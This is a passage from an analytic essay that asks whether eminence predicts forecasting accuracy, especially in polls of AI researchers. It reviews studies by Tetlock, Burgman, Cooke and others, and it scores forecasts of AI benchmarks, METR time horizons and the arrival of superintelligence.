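Tetlock also compared experts with one another. Qualifications and access to classified information didn't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, and Collins adds that years of experience didn't either. The difference was in how they thought. The worse forecasters, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, applied one big idea everywhere and often called things certain or impossible. The better ones, the foxes, drew on many sources and readily changed direction.

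Gardner and Tetlock conclude in Cato Unbound that the value of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes for political prediction is "disconcertingly close to zero". They argue that knowledge improves political forecasts only up to roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. In AI, knowledge probably keeps helping beyond that level, because an outsider can't easily judge a technical obstacle, but it might stop helping well before a researcher is eminent enough to earn a fellowship.

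Better-known experts seem to have forecast worse in Tetlock's study. The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes his finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, and Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a New Yorker review saying that the better known and more often quoted people were, the less reliable their guesses were. However, these experts were known from television panels and newspaper columns. Producers may pick guests because they sound sure of themselves, whereas AAAI's committee picks Fellows for their research. The finding therefore applies better to the few AI researchers whom reporters call often than to Fellows in general.

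DellaVigna and Pope's experiment is a closer test because they measured eminence the way elite polls do. Among their academics, accuracy did not correlate with citations, academic rank, field, or experience with similar experiments. However, the experts' mean forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual ones.

Reputation among colleagues might capture something that citation counts miss. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this in six workshops held in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 specialists in subjects such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. Participants introduced themselves (in some workshops, for about a minute each) and then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone would do on a set of factual questions. A person's status was the average rating from colleagues. Participants then answered five to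 ten questions from their own field, with the correct answers taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and official databases. They answered again after seeing and discussing one another's estimates.

People agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves matched their colleagues' ratings of them (a correlation of 0.85), and in every workshop higher ratings went to people with more years of experience. The table shows how well these ratings predicted accuracy. A positive correlation means that higher-rated experts came closer to the truth. (Burgman and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

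| Workshop | Experts | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. But in a group of 20, only correlations above about 0.44 are significant, so a modest effect could easily go undetected in a single workshop. Nine of the 12 correlations are positive. Pooling the six workshops gives a correlation of about 0.19 before discussion, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.37, and almost the same afterwards. This is weak evidence that respected people do slightly better.

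Even if that hint is right, the advantage is small. A correlation of 0.19 means that status accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. An organiser who kept only the most respected third of such a group would raise the typical individual's accuracy by about a fifth of a standard deviation. By comparison, taking the median of everyone's forecasts in the 2022 tournament improved on individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. (An organiser can take the median of an elite sample too, so the two gains are not rivals unless insisting on eminence leaves very few people to combine.)

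Burgman and colleagues also compared the most respected person in each workshop with the group's average. The average did about as well or better, except in the risk analysis workshop, where the most respected person narrowly beat it. The comparison favors the group because it uses that person's answers from before the discussion and the group's average from after it, and discussion improved accuracy in all six workshops. In the frog workshop, several of the most experienced people improved greatly once they had clarified what the questions meant. This counts against one-line polls such as Etzioni's, which gave the Fellows no chance to ask what he meant.

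*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 people with knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, likewise found no clear difference in accuracy by age or between people with and without the title of doctor or professor. Those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who had published none. But everyone in a survey of conference authors has published, so this finding doesn't help distinguish between them.

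### Weighting experts by their citations

An elite poll is an extreme kind of weighting in which people above some level of eminence get one vote each and everyone else gets none. Cooke and colleagues tested a milder version on experts who had helped the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate the consequences of nuclear accidents. There were seven panels of four to eight internationally reputed experts, and each panel had answered between 8 and 55 test questions for which the true answers were available.

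For each quantity, each expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, fit the results at least as badly as the expert being scored. Cooke and colleagues multiplied this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges were, because anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range.

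They then combined each panel's answers in three ways. The first gave everyone equal weight. The second weighted experts by how many papers by the other panellists cited them. The third weighted them by their scores on the test questions and dropped those who did badly. The table shows the combined scores, and higher is better.

| Panel | Equal weights | Citation weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
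| Early health effects | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.169 |
| Radiation doses inside the body | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.644 |
| Soil and plants | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Animals in the food chain | 0.199 | 0.285 | 0.840 |
| Wet deposition | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| Dry deposition | 0.0003 | 0.061 | 0.118 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.382 |

Citation weights beat equal weights on the last four panels. Cooke and colleagues also report a tiny lead for citation weights on soil and plants, where every method failed, but citation weights did much worse than equal weights on early health effects. Performance weights came first everywhere, partly because they were tested on the same questions used to set them. Their advantage shrinks when researchers set the weights on some questions and test them on others, and in some reanalyses it is no longer statistically significant.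 The comparison between citation weights and equal weights doesn't have this problem.

The individual scores explain why the results are so uneven. In three of the seven panels, the most cited member also had the best combined score, compared with about one expected by chance. But in the panel on radiation doses, the most cited member had the worst calibration of the six. In the wet deposition panel, none of the other members had cited the best scorer. Citations seem to carry some information about accuracy, but relying on them occasionally gives the most weight to the wrong person.

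Cooke and colleagues also tested leaving out the less cited experts altogether, as an elite poll does. For four panels, they removed every expert whom no other member had cited. Removing one of the seven experts on early health effects lowered the calibration score of the performance-weighted answer from 0.39 to 0.02. The equally weighted answer improved for wet deposition, got worse for atmospheric dispersion and early health effects, and stayed the same for dry deposition. Cooke and colleagues concluded that the data did not support using citations to decide whom to ask.

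They counted only citations between panel members, just 37 on some panels, while Müller and Bostrom used a worldwide ranking for TOP100, and this difference could matter. Everyone on the panels was also already eminent, so comparing them may reveal little about how eminent scientists differ from the rest. Both methods favour older scientists, however.

### Scored forecasts about AI

Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

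| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent gives 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four questions.

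The experts' optimism about AI, rather than their knowledge of it, may explain why they were more accurate on those questions. People who work on a technology perhaps tend to expect more of it, which helps their score when the technology does well. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, where it made them less accurate. They thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters said $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, and individuals in both failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

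An earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Steinhardt's own predictions and those from the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, and professional superforecasters were furthest off. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This suggests that specialists learn from feedback about their own field, but it does not show that more eminent researchers forecast better.

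People with less experience in AI can also forecast well. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter, forecast AI progress in 2025. Only about 15 percent had more than five years' experience in AI. The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best AI score at the end of the year was 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were further off on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62 percent, actual 82 percent) and on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies (forecast $16 billion, actual $30.4 billion).

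No group of eminent researchers answered the same survey, so nobody knows whether Fellows would have forecast more accurately. But a group of mostly beginners predicted several benchmark results nearly correctly, which suggests that forecasting AI a year ahead doesn't require a long career.

A more recent check comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, whose spring 2026 survey included a question about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview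 of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, and the median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours half of the time. The 27-hour figure uses a different success rate and a new, harder set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the forecast. But if the 80 percent horizon has grown at the same pace since May, it passed eight hours in about October and is now roughly 12 hours.

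Neither the institute's account of the tournament nor its report on the spring survey breaks down scores by citations, rank or honours. LEAP could do this for its own members, but the result would mean little because only ten of its 76 computer scientists are among the 200 most cited authors in AI. Comparing those ten with the other 66 would reliably detect a difference in accuracy only if it were nearly a full standard deviation, about five times the gap between the best and worst groups in the 2022 tournament. Detecting a gap as small as the 2022 one would require about 480 people in each group.

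### The 2016 answers in December 2026

None of the 80 Fellows who replied chose "in the next 10 years", one of the four options for when superintelligence would arrive. They were right, since that period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence.

They deserve little credit for this as forecasters, because most AI researchers would probably have avoided that option in 2016, as would the typical attendee of Müller and Bostrom's AGI conferences. A question that everyone answers the same way can't show who forecasts better.

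The second option, "in the next 10–25 years", is open until March 2041. If superintelligence arrives before then, the six Fellows who chose it will have been right and the other 74 wrong; otherwise, the six will have been wrong. The 20 who said "never" could be proved wrong at any time but can't ever be proved right. Much the same is true, within the lifetime of anyone now alive, of the Fellow who wrote "Centuries most likely".

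Even a clear outcome in 2041 would be weak evidence of how well the Fellows forecast. They gave no probabilities, so someone who was almost sure of "more than 25 years" would get the same score as someone who thought it barely more likely than the alternatives. All 80 answers also concern one event. They are weaker evidence than 80 answers to different questions because a single surprise, such as the success of deep learning, can make nearly everyone wrong at once. And Etzioni named no judge, so people might well disagree about whether the event had happened.

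Müller and Bostrom asked for probabilities, so their survey is easier to score in principle. Their four groups' median dates for a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence ranged from 2020 to 2024. Those dates have all passed, and no machine could do most human professions by then. That outcome is consistent with a 10 percent forecast, and it gives a typical member of each group the same excellent Brier score, 0.01. The groups' scores will start to differ only around the dates they gave for an even chance, the earliest of which is 2040.

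One forecast from the broad 2016 survey has already gone badly wrong. The conference authors' combined answer gave AI an even chance of being able to do mathematical research good enough for top journals by around 2059. AI has since proved major open conjectures and solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The survey's description was demanding, since AI had to do such work routinely and come up with the theorems as well as prove them, but AI was proving results of that quality more than 30 years before the forecast date.

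Ordinary conference authors forecast poorly on this question, but no elite group answered it, so we can't tell whether the Fellows or the most cited authors would have done better. A Fellow who remembered decades of disappointment with automated reasoning might have given an even later date.

### Is long-range judgement a different skill?

Supporters of elite samples can reply that none of these studies tested the judgment they value in eminent researchers. Burgman's participants estimated facts, DellaVigna and Pope's predicted experimental results, and Tetlock's predicted political events. Deciding whether a research method can lead to human-level AI over several decades requires a sense of which problems are deep and which can be solved with more effort, and perhaps people gain that sense only through a long and successful career.

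In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views about risks to humanity by 2100. Epoch AI likewise found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. These findings give some support to defenders of elite samples. If short-run scores don't favour either side of the long-run dispute, they can fairly argue that a Fellow's poor record of forecasting next year's benchmarks wouldn't discredit the same Fellow's forecast for 2060.

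But that defence leaves the Fellow with no forecasting record. Long careers also may not train people for this kind of forecast. Burgman and colleagues note that experience improves judgement where feedback is quick and unambiguous, as in weather forecasting, where forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. A researcher who made a 30-year forecast in 1986 would have learned the result in 2016, the year of Etzioni's poll, and would have had no chance to practise before answering it.

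A better argument for the eminent is that many of them became famous by betting early on a line of research whose promise others had not yet seen. Some were surely lucky, since a field in which people back many different methods will produce winners even if nobody has any foresight. But fame should still be some evidence of foresight. Suppose one researcher in ten has real foresight and picks a winning method 30 percent of the time, while the rest do so 10 percent of the time. A quarter of the winners will then have foresight, compared with a tenth of the whole field.

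The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound. It shows only that eminent researchers may be better at judging which methods will work, not that they are better at predicting when. Geoffrey Hinton was right to back neural networks for decades, but he later abandoned his forecast of how long they would take to surpass people.
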